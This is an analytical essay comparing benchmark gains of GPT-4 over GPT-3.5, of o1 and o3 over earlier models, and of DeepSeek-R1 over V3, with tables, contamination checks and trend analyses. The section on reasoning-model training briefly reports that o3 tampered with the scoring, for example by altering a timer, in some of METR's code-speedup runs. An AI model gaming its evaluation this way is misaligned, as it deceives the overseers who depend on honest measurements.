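Most of these results are scaled scores or grades, which don't convert to log-odds. Nine are shares of the available marks, and all nine rose by more than 0.5 in log-odds. The smallest gain was 0.81, in chemistry, and the largest finite gain was 2.01, on easy LeetCode problems.

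### Seven benchmarks, two comparators

OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on MMLU and DROP, which had already been used to test GPT-3, and on five other benchmarks. In HellaSwag the model picks the ending that best fits a description of an everyday scene, in WinoGrande it works out what a pronoun refers to, and in HumanEval it writes short Python functions. ARC consists of school science questions, and GSM8K of primary-school math word problems. The last two columns compare GPT-4 with the best earlier result from any system outside OpenAI, including systems built for that one benchmark.

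| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in points | Log-odds gain | Best earlier result | Log-odds gain over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% | 16.4 | 1.00 | 75.2% | 0.74 |
| HellaSwag | 85.5% | 95.3% | 9.8 | 1.24 | 85.6% | 1.23 |
| ARC | 85.2% | 96.3% | 11.1 | 1.51 | 86.5% | 1.40 |
| WinoGrande | 81.6% | 87.5% | 5.9 | 0.46 | 85.1% | 0.20 |
| DROP (F1) | 64.1 | 80.9 | 16.8 | 0.86 | 88.4 | −0.59 |
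| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% | 18.9 | 0.78 | 65.8% | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 57.1% | 92.0% | 34.9 | 2.16 | 87.3% | 0.51 |

GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 clears the 0.5 threshold on six of the seven tests and just misses it on WinoGrande. GPT-4 also beats the best earlier result on six tests, but its gain clears the threshold on only four (57%). By the working definition, GPT-4 was a broad jump over OpenAI's previous model but narrowly missed being one over the whole field. It was still a big change from 2020, when GPT-3 beat the record on three of 29 tests.

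The two comparators differ most on code. CodeT, a system that ran on GPT-3.5, held the previous HumanEval record of 65.8%. It had the model write many candidate programs and tests, then picked a program that did well on the tests. Most of GPT-4's gain on this benchmark was therefore already achievable by running GPT-3.5 many times.

The GSM8K gain probably overstates GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5. OpenAI included part of the benchmark's training set, though not its test questions, in GPT-4's training data. It also reports using a prompt that asked GPT-4 to write out its working, but mentions no such prompt for GPT-3.5. In its technical report, OpenAI recommends treating the result as between a fair test without task-specific training and full fine-tuning.

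### A check by outsiders

*AGIEval* (2023), a benchmark from outside OpenAI, collects 8,062 questions from Chinese and American tests, including university entrance exams, law exams and mathematics contests. It tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT (at the time a GPT-3.5 model) on 20 tasks with no solved examples in the prompt. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT on all 20.

They then repeated the test, asking each model to reason step by step before answering. The next table shows results from both versions of the test, along with OpenAI's own results on the seven benchmarks and the nine exams that convert to log-odds.

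| Set of tests | Gained 0.5 log-odds or more | Median gain in points | Median log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, all | 15 of 16 | 17.9 | 1.20 |
| OpenAI's, mathematics and coding | 5 of 5 | 18.9 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI's, everything else | 10 of 11 | 16.8 | 1.06 |
| AGIEval, mathematics | 2 of 5 | 9.3 | 0.44 |
| AGIEval, everything else | 13 of 15 | 14.3 | 0.63 |
| AGIEval with working, mathematics | 5 of 5 | 17.3 | 0.77 |
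| AGIEval with working, everything else | 14 of 15 | 16.6 | 0.73 |

The outside results confirm that the jump was broad, but it was typically a little over half as large as in OpenAI's own selection. Mathematics gained less than the other subjects with an ordinary prompt, and about as much when both models wrote out their working, contrary to the impression that it gained most. In the clearest case, SAT mathematics, asking for working raised ChatGPT's score from 43% to 71% and GPT-4's from 65% to 95%.

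GPT-4 was still weak at hard mathematics. It solved 48% of the contest problems in AGIEval's sample of the MATH benchmark, even when asked to show its working, and 15% of the fill-in questions from the Chinese entrance exam. Asking for working helped on some tests but lowered GPT-4's scores in Chinese, geography and biology.

These figures leave out AGIEval's other setting, in which the prompt contained solved examples. The team had found that chat models struggled to follow the pattern of the examples through a chat interface, so they ran ChatGPT through an older one, but GPT-4 was available only through chat. Some of the results were odd, such as ChatGPT beating GPT-4 on MATH by 30% to 25%, and it's hard to know how much of that was due to the models rather than the interfaces.

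### Other languages

OpenAI had MMLU machine-translated into 26 languages. In 24 of them, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 did in English. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) gives some of GPT-4's scores: 85.5% in English, 83.7% in German, 80.9% in Latvian, 78.5% in Swahili and 77.5% in Welsh. The two exceptions were Marathi and Telugu, at 67% and 62%.

This result is impressive, but it measures the gain over GPT-3.5 only in English, because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-3.5's scores on the translations. GPT-3.5 may already have done decently in German, for example.

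The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which accompanied a later OpenAI model, directly compares GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in a few African languages, using a small reading test written for the purpose. GPT-4 improved from 22% to 42% in Amharic (a log-odds gain of 0.92), from 32% to 42% in Hausa (0.41) and from 28% to 42% in Yoruba (0.60). The advance therefore extended to languages with little text online, although the scores were still poor.

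### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil that OpenAI may have tested GPT-4 on its own training data. Their best evidence was an experiment in which the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy Codeforces problems. The model, whose training data mostly stopped in September 2021, solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

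OpenAI checked whether test questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data. It removed spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training text, took three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and searched for exact matches. It then rescored each exam without the matching questions and reported the lower score. On most exams the difference was small. On HumanEval the check flagged a quarter of the problems, and removing them lowered GPT-4's score from 67.0% to 65.6%. OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-Bench were in the training data, so it dropped that benchmark.

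A search for exact strings can't find reworded questions or discussions of the answers, so the check is weaker than the small differences suggest. However, OpenAI used the newest public papers for the olympiads and AP essays, and bought 2022–2023 editions of practice exams for the rest. Leaks affect the breadth count only if they helped GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5. They probably did to some extent, since larger models memorise more, but leaks alone are unlikely to explain gains across so many subjects. The reported level of performance is least reliable for coding contests.

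### The bar exam percentile

The bar exam result got the most attention. GPT-4's reported gain of 80 percentile points over GPT-3.5 was far larger than its gain on any similar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) at first accepted the score of 298 and examined where the 90th-percentile figure came from.

The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. The likeliest basis is a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against more suitable groups:

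| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first row comes from an Illinois chart for July. For the other two rows, Martínez estimated the mean and spread of scores from official data and assumed the scores were normally distributed, so those percentiles are approximate.

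Martínez also checked the score itself. He reproduced the multiple-choice half but doubted the essay half because of how the original researchers had marked it. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) repeats two of the complaints, that the researchers didn't use the standard marking guides and that they presented only GPT-4's best runs. It adds that nobody outside OpenAI can verify the claim that the bar questions weren't in the training data. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile.

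Martínez seems to have the better argument about the percentile. A comparison group made up mainly of people who have failed once is plainly wrong for a claim about "test takers" in general. The correction also makes the bar exam result more consistent with GPT-4's other results, since the low essay percentiles match its flat scores in English and GRE writing.

The choice of comparison group affects GPT-4's percentile but not the rise in score from 213 to 298, which Martínez himself calls an impressive leap. Percentiles exaggerate changes in the middle of a distribution, where many candidates have similar scores. In the July results he used, a 16-point rise from 282 to 298 moves a candidate from the 50th percentile to the 68th.

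### About 13 points on the ECI

GPT-4 scores about 126 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores about 113, with an interval from 105 to 118. The intervals don't overlap, so GPT-4 was clearly the stronger model.

The 13-point gap is roughly what would be expected from the benchmark results. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, like WeirdML, it corresponds to a gain of 1.06 log-odds. Epoch AI measures progress of six points a year for the best non-reasoning models, so the gap equals a little over two years of progress at that rate.

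But the exact size of the gap is uncertain, ranging from about four points to 13 depending on which versions are compared. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores 122, four points below the March original. That may reflect a real change in the model, but the two intervals overlap and noise could easily account for the difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also varies, from 113 in the June version to 118 in the November 2023 version.

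### Four months or three years

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 three and a half months later. The public saw the whole gain in that time, which is a large part of why it felt sudden.

The interval was longer inside OpenAI. OpenAI says it trained GPT-3.5 about a year before it launched GPT-4, as a "test run" of a rebuilt training system. It also spent six months adjusting GPT-4's behaviour before release, so the underlying model must have existed by September 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

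The measured rate of progress on MMLU depends heavily on the starting point. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. In log-odds, the first gain was 1.09 and the second was 1.00, so slightly more than half of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had occurred by GPT-3.5. The average over the full 34 months was about 0.74 log-odds a year. Measuring only from ChatGPT to GPT-4 gives a rate more than four times as high.

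Competitors had also closed part of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on some benchmarks. Flan-PaLM, a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM, held the MMLU record of 75.2%, about a quarter of the way from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in log-odds. On GSM8K, a specially trained version of DeepMind's Chinchilla had closed three quarters of the gap. On HellaSwag and ARC, no model before GPT-4 had scored much above GPT-3.5. Google had not opened PaLM to the public, so people could read about these results in papers but could not see them by using a chatbot.

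No single rival came close to GPT-4 across the full range of benchmarks. On the ECI, Meta's LLaMA-65B, released three weeks before GPT-4, scores 110, Google's PaLM 2-L, from May 2023, scores 115, and Anthropic's Claude 2, from July, scores 120. No other developer's model scored higher than GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus did in February 2024, by a fraction of a point.

### What OpenAI predicted

OpenAI had known roughly how good one measure of GPT-4 would be before it finished training the model. That measure was the loss, or prediction error, on OpenAI's own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The company trained a series of much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their results:

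L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and c is the part of the error that no amount of computing power would remove. The smaller models used up to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the main training run began, without using any results from that run, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

Loss is hard to interpret, since nobody knows in advance what a given value means for a bar exam. OpenAI therefore tried to predict a more practical result, the share of attempts at a HumanEval problem that succeed. It used this relationship, where α and k are positive constants:

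−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

If the left-hand side is 3.0 for a small model (a typical pass rate of 5%) and falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase in computing power, its next three values are 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27. These correspond to pass rates of 11%, 18% and 28%. The pass rate rises unevenly, but the left-hand side shrinks by the same proportion each time, so a few small models are enough to project it.

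The method extrapolates from the pass rates of smaller models, so it doesn't work for problems they never solve. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using models trained with up to 1,000 times less computing power. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

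This is good evidence that at least some of the jump was foreseeable, though OpenAI selected which predictions to show. The company published no advance predictions for MMLU or for any exam. It also reported a trend that would have misled it. Larger models had been getting worse at a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. GPT-4 reversed that trend.

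OpenAI credits GPT-4's abilities mainly to pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text, so their breadth may come mainly from that stage. OpenAI says that later training on human feedback doesn't improve exam results. On a set of multiple-choice exams, the model averaged 73.7% before that training and 74.0% after it. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, the pre-trained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came from human feedback.

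Outsiders could not have made the same predictions, because they didn't know how much computing power OpenAI was using or how its small models had performed. They could still notice when models were close to a particular result. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 got 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions right. Its first two choices included the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that a language model would probably pass that part of the exam soon, and GPT-4 did so within three months.

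## OpenAI o1 and o3 (2024–2025): the first reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, eighteen months after GPT-4. The finished o1 followed in December and o3 in April 2025. OpenAI had credited GPT-4's abilities mainly to pre-training. For o1 it added a long stage of reinforcement learning, which taught the model to write out its working before answering.

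### How a reasoning model is trained

GPT-4 could already write out its working when asked, and this often raised its scores. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning made o1 much better at it. OpenAI has described the method only in outline (the Chinese company DeepSeek later published more about its own model, DeepSeek-R1), but a simple version works like this:

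1. The developer picks a problem with a known answer, such as a contest question.
2. The model makes several attempts at it, say 16, each with its own working.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training process adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with an above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely.

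In symbols, the adjustment is proportional to

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(attempt i)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average reward, p is the probability that the model gives to that attempt, and ∇ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises log p fastest. If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

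Nobody has to grade the model's reasoning steps during training. If the model reaches the right answer more often when it checks its result, it will start checking more. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working.

In this version, the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every attempt gets exactly the average reward. The developer therefore needs many problems of suitable difficulty and a cheap, reliable way to mark millions of attempts. Mathematical answers can be checked against answer keys, and code can be run against tests. But a person or another model has to judge a legal opinion or a short story, which is slower, and the model being trained may learn what pleases the judge. This is why Epoch AI calls mathematics and programming natural targets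 for reinforcement learning.

Automatic marking isn't foolproof either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked o3 to make a piece of code run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer.

OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. It illustrated this with AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. On the 2024 exam, o1 got 74% of the questions right with one attempt at each, 83% when it gave the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring system chose the answer from 1,000 attempts.

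Repeated attempts helped the older GPT-4o much less. Taking its most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score only from 9% to 13%, still far below o1's. On HumanEval, by contrast, CodeT had achieved most of GPT-4's gain by running GPT-3.5 many times.

### o1 compared with GPT-4o

The table combines results from the launch post and the *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a safety report on the finished model. The last column compares o1 with GPT-4o, which had been OpenAI's main model since May 2024.

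| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 3.34 |
| MATH, contest problems | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 2.49 |
| MathVista, mathematics with images | 63.8% | — | 73.9% | 0.47 |
| Codeforces rating (percentile) | 808 (11th) | 1,258 (62nd) | 1,673 (89th) | — |
| GPQA Diamond, all | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 1.20 |
| GPQA physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 2.17 |
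| GPQA chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 1.00 |
| GPQA biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 0.34 |
| MMLU, English | 88.7% | 90.8% | 92.3% | 0.42 |
| MMLU, average of 14 other languages | 81.0% | 86.7% | 87.7% | 0.51 |
| MMMU, university questions with images | 69.1% | — | 78.2% | 0.47 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38% | 42% | 47% | 0.37 |
| PersonQA, facts about people | 50% | 55% | 55% | 0.20 |
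| Virology troubleshooting | about 41% | — | 59% | 0.73 |
| BioLP-Bench, faults in lab protocols | about 20% | 36% | 33–34% | 0.70 |

GPT-4o's scores on the last two tests are calculated from the lead OpenAI reported for the newer models. OpenAI generally gave o1 the maximum thinking time in the launch results, so part of the gain comes from extra computation while answering.

On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, o1's gains over GPT-4o varied greatly by subject. Its score rose from GPT-4o's 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, but by less than eight points in biology. The biology result is also very noisy, because OpenAI's scores suggest the set had only 19 biology questions. When each model's most common answer out of 64 attempts was graded, o1 would have got 13 of those right and GPT-4o 12. Physics questions usually need several steps of calculation, which o1's training rewards.

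The appendix to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) has more comparisons, which use the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and o1 at its "high" setting.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, bugs in real software | 33.2% | 41.0% | 0.33 |
| SWE-Lancer, paid software jobs | 32.6% | 32.1% | −0.02 |
| Aider polyglot, coding exercises | 30.7% | 64.6% | 1.42 |
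| OpenAI's own instruction-following test | 29.2% | 51.3% | 0.94 |
| MultiChallenge, long conversations | 27.8% | 44.9% | 0.75 |
| COLLIE, writing to exact constraints | 50.2% | 95.3% | 3.00 |
| IFEval, instructions a program can check | 81.0% | 92.2% | 1.02 |
| Multi-IF, instructions over several turns | 60.9% | 77.9% | 0.82 |

Coding scores rose less evenly than mathematics scores. o1 doubled the score on short exercises but did only slightly better than GPT-4o on the real bugs in SWE-bench. On SWE-Lancer, o1 earned $160,000 and GPT-4o earned $163,000, though OpenAI later fixed some faults in the benchmark that had affected these amounts. o1 couldn't run code or edit files itself on SWE-bench, so OpenAI used a scaffold that did this for it, and this setup may have lowered its score.

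Leaving out Codeforces, whose ratings don't convert to log-odds, and counting GPQA once, there are 19 tests:

| Set of tests | Gained 0.5 log-odds or more | Median gain in points | Median log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | 3 of 6 | 22 | 0.94 |
| Everything else | 9 of 13 | about 13 | 0.73 |
| All | 12 of 19 | about 13 | 0.73 |

By the working definition, o1 narrowly misses being a broad jump over GPT-4o, because 63% of tests cleared the threshold and the definition requires two thirds. The margin is too small to support a strong conclusion. Three of the tests that missed were within 0.1 of the threshold, and the average of MMLU in other languages passed by 0.01.

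Surprisingly, a larger share of tests passed outside mathematics and coding than inside, but five of the nine passes outside those fields are instruction-following tests. A program can check many of the instructions, such as a required length or a forbidden word, so these tests have something in common with mathematics. The weakest gains outside mathematics and coding were on SimpleQA and PersonQA, which mostly test what a model remembers.

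On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), o1 scores 142.7 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.1. That 13.6-point gap is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. With a gap that large, o1 should gain 1.09 log-odds over GPT-4o on a benchmark whose scores rise as slowly with ECI as WeirdML's do, but it gained less than that on 14 of the 19 tests. The index therefore seems to overstate the typical gain, probably because it relies heavily on the kind of benchmark on which o1 excelled.

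The finished o1 didn't improve on o1-preview on every benchmark. Given ten attempts at each of 75 machine-learning competitions, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of them, and o1 did so in 24%. The two models scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

### 54 of 57 subjects, by a few points

OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects, which was the company's clearest evidence that the gains were broad. If the two models had been equally good, o1 would have won about half the subjects by chance, so 54 is strong evidence of a general improvement.

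The improvement was small in most subjects. GPT-4o scored 88.7% overall, and o1 raised that by only 3.6 points, which is three or four more right answers in a subject with 100 questions. If every subject had gained the average amount, all 57 would have risen but none would have cleared the 0.5 threshold. However, there was little room left for improvement, and o1 removed about a third of GPT-4o's errors, some of which may have been due to faults in the test.

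OpenAI published conflicting MMLU scores for o1-preview and o1. The launch post gives o1-preview 92.3% and o1 90.8%, while the system card reverses the two scores. The system card is probably right, since o1 also beat o1-preview in all 14 other languages.

Those translations are a useful check because GPT-4o had more room to improve in most of them. OpenAI used professional translators, whereas it had used machine translation for GPT-4. Scores rose in every language, by between 5 and 13 points, and seven of the 14 languages cleared the threshold. Yoruba gained the most, from 62.0% to 75.4% (0.63 log-odds), and English gained the least. The small English gain therefore partly reflects a lack of room, but even in the other languages the typical gain was only about 0.5 log-odds.

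### Facts and writing

Reasoning can help a model avoid mistakes, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. On SimpleQA, o1 gave more correct answers than GPT-4o. It also gave fewer false ones (44% compared with 61%), partly because it declined to answer more often. But o1-mini did worse than GPT-4o mini, the non-reasoning model of similar rank. It got 7% of SimpleQA and 20% of PersonQA right, compared with 9% and 28% for GPT-4o mini, even though its ECI score of 136.6 is almost ten points higher.

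OpenAI also asked people to compare answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o without knowing which model had written them. The requests were difficult and open-ended.

| Type of request | Result |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | Large preference for o1-preview |
| Coding | Large preference for o1-preview |
| Mathematics | Large preference for o1-preview |
| Personal writing | Preference for GPT-4o |

The first three results come from OpenAI's post, which adds only that people did not prefer o1-preview for some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that one of these tasks was personal writing, for which people preferred GPT-4o. Human preference is a better test of writing than most benchmarks because it doesn't depend on an answer key.

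OpenAI's persuasion tests also did not show the o1 models writing clearly better than GPT-4o. When people compared short political messages written for social media, they found the latest GPT-4o more persuasive than o1, which won 47.1% of the comparisons. When people rated arguments meant to change someone's mind on Reddit, GPT-4o and all the o1 models scored between roughly the 80th and 90th percentiles of human replies.

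GPT-4 had also scored no better than GPT-3.5 on the English and GRE writing exams. Writing has been an exception to two large advances in a row, although exam essays and personal writing are different tasks.

### o3 compared with o1

*Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI used about ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter.

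Fewer scores are available for a direct comparison. In the next table, o3's results on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA come from Beebom, a technology news site, and its MMMU score comes from Research & Development World. The last two rows come from the system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025), for which OpenAI tested a newer version of o1.

| Benchmark | o1 | o3 | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
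| SWE-bench Verified | 41.0% | 69.1% | 1.17 |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.3% | 83.3% | 0.38 |
| MMMU | 78.2% | 82.9% | 0.30 |
| PersonQA, correct answers | 47% | 59% | 0.48 |
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 47% | 49% | 0.08 |

All five scores rose, but only SWE-bench Verified cleared the threshold. Five tests are too few to judge breadth, but these results look more like a concentrated gain than a broad one. Part of the SWE-bench gain comes from letting o3 use tools, which o1 lacked.

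The advance looks even smaller when o3 is compared with the best earlier model from any developer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a few weeks before o3, scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 81.7% on MMMU. o3 improved on those scores by 0.24 and 0.08 log-odds, respectively. It is 4.4 points above o1 on the ECI but only 2.4 above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some evidence suggests that performance also improved on less academic work. OpenAI reports that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks, and that o3's strengths included business consulting and creative ideas. METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks that take people about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, which was longer than METR had projected from earlier models.

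**ARC-AGI.** The most dramatic result, and the most confusion, came from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI showed that an early version, o3-preview, scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with the limits lifted. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores for the publicly released o3: 41% at the low thinking setting and 53% at medium.

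O3-preview and the released o3 were different models. OpenAI told ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, that o3-preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and that the released model would use less computing power per puzzle. At the high setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but it tended to finish the easier puzzles first, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

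Even 53% was a real advance over the roughly 30% that ARC Prize gives as the usual ceiling for models that write a single chain of thought. But the released o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that appeared in March 2025.

o3 answered more PersonQA questions correctly than o1, but the share of questions on which it made something up also rose, from 16% to 33%. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. Of the questions they did answer, o1 got about 75% right and o3 about 64%. That makes o3 worse for a user who can't check the answers, even though its accuracy score is higher. False answers on SimpleQA also rose, from 44% to 51%.

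o3 also did worse on some tests of which instructions to obey. When a user's request conflicted with the operator's basic instructions, o3 followed the right one 79% of the time, down from 85% for o1. In a test where the model plays a mathematics tutor and must not reveal the answer, its success rate fell from 100% to 91% in one version and stayed at 99% in the other. It improved on conflicts between a user and an app's developer, from 77% to 86%, so the results were mixed.

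### Two trend lines

Neither comparison with an earlier model shows how surprising these releases were. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the ECI scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models, using only models that set a new record for their type. The non-reasoning line, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises six points a year, while the reasoning line, which starts with o1-mini, rises 14.

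In mid-September 2024 the reasoning line stands at about 137.3 and the older line at 132.7. The gap equals about nine months of progress at the old pace, and it keeps growing from then on.

Epoch also calculated a 90% prediction interval around each line, the range in which the next record-setting model should fall nine times out of ten. To do this, it refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the ECI data and allowed for the usual scatter of models around the line. The next table compares the OpenAI models with the older trend.

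| Model | Release | ECI | Older trend | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.7 | 127.4–137.8 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.7 | 127.4–137.8 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 129.0–139.2 |

The first two models were above the trend but within its normal range. The finished o1 was well outside that range, at 8.4 points above the trend line, or about 16 months of progress at the old pace. Even the lower end of o1's 90% interval, 140.9, is above the top of the range. On this measure, the break with the trend came with o1 in December, three months after the more publicized launch.

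This interval wasn't available in 2024, because Epoch fitted the older line later, using ten models, five of which came out after o1-preview. Those five were strong, so they raise the line and make o1-preview look less unusual. A line fitted only to the five models that had set records by June 2024 rises just 2.3 points a year and predicts a score of 129.2 for mid-September. o1-preview beat that by 6.6 points, about twice its margin over Epoch's line. Five models are too few for a reliable trend, especially when GPT-4's score could be off by four or five points, but a forecaster at the time would probably have been more surprised by o1-preview than Epoch's interval suggests.

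Reasoning may not explain all of the gains, because non-reasoning models were also improving. The highest ECI score among them rose from 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, looked for a single change of pace in the best ECI scores overall and placed it in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. That date is uncertain because the data are noisy, so reasoning models could still have caused the change, but the analysis suggests that other improvements were under way at the same time.

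### "Have AI capabilities accelerated?"

Epoch AI had tested the idea of a speed-up more formally in April 2026, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. The analysis used four measures:

- The ECI.
- METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Epoch used its logarithm, so a straight line means steady doubling.
- A mathematics index, which combines results from MATH, FrontierMath and several contests.
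- An index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

It then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five accelerated smoothly: a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

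A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the early releases, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more release and repeated the process. The main test was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also checked whether removing a single release, or a tenth of the period, changed which curve ranked first, and whether the conclusions held under four ways of selecting the data.

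Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On all three, reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast. In the September data, the jump was 4.6 points, measured between the two lines at o1-preview's release, and the rate of improvement rose from six points a year to 14.

This is good evidence that progress on those three measures sped up, but weaker evidence about the shape of the acceleration or its cause. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the data can't establish a precise growth rate. Epoch also points out that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, used more computing power on each answer and had models write out their reasoning. Comparing release dates can't separate the effects of these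 changes.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks with such tight limits. Another possible explanation is that the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change of pace.

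If the WeirdML result is real, the speed-up did not extend to some programming tasks either, which fits o1's lack of progress on SWE-Lancer. The analysis has little evidence about other fields, because the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch therefore warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

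## DeepSeek-R1 and other models released with and without reasoning training

o1 may differ from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning training, so comparing the two can't show how much that training added. A better test is a pair of models that share a base model, meaning the model as it stands after pre-training, before the developer has taught it to chat, follow instructions or reason. The best-documented pair comes from DeepSeek. It released DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025.

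### What a shared base model holds fixed

V3 and R1 both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so neither size nor pre-training data can explain a difference between them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that their filter for benchmark questions couldn't catch reworded ones, but both models shared these flaws.

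R1's answers are longer, averaging 8,793 tokens of working per problem on a set of 2024 contest problems, so part of its advantage comes from using more computing power on each question. But extra computing power alone doesn't seem to be enough. GPT-4o solved 25% of the same problems, while R1 solved 62%. As with o1, repeated attempts barely narrowed the gap, even though 16 GPT-4o attempts combined used more tokens than R1 did.

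V3 also had some reasoning training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1-type model, a technique called distillation. The effect may have been large. The base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the start of its reinforcement learning, while V3 solved 39.2% and R1 solved 79.8%. In log-odds, V3 had covered about 40% of the distance from the base model to R1, so comparing V3 with R1 probably understates what reasoning training can do in mathematics.

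Finally, R1 had its own training in writing, safety and other general tasks. That matters for the breadth of its gains.

### Eighteen rises and two falls

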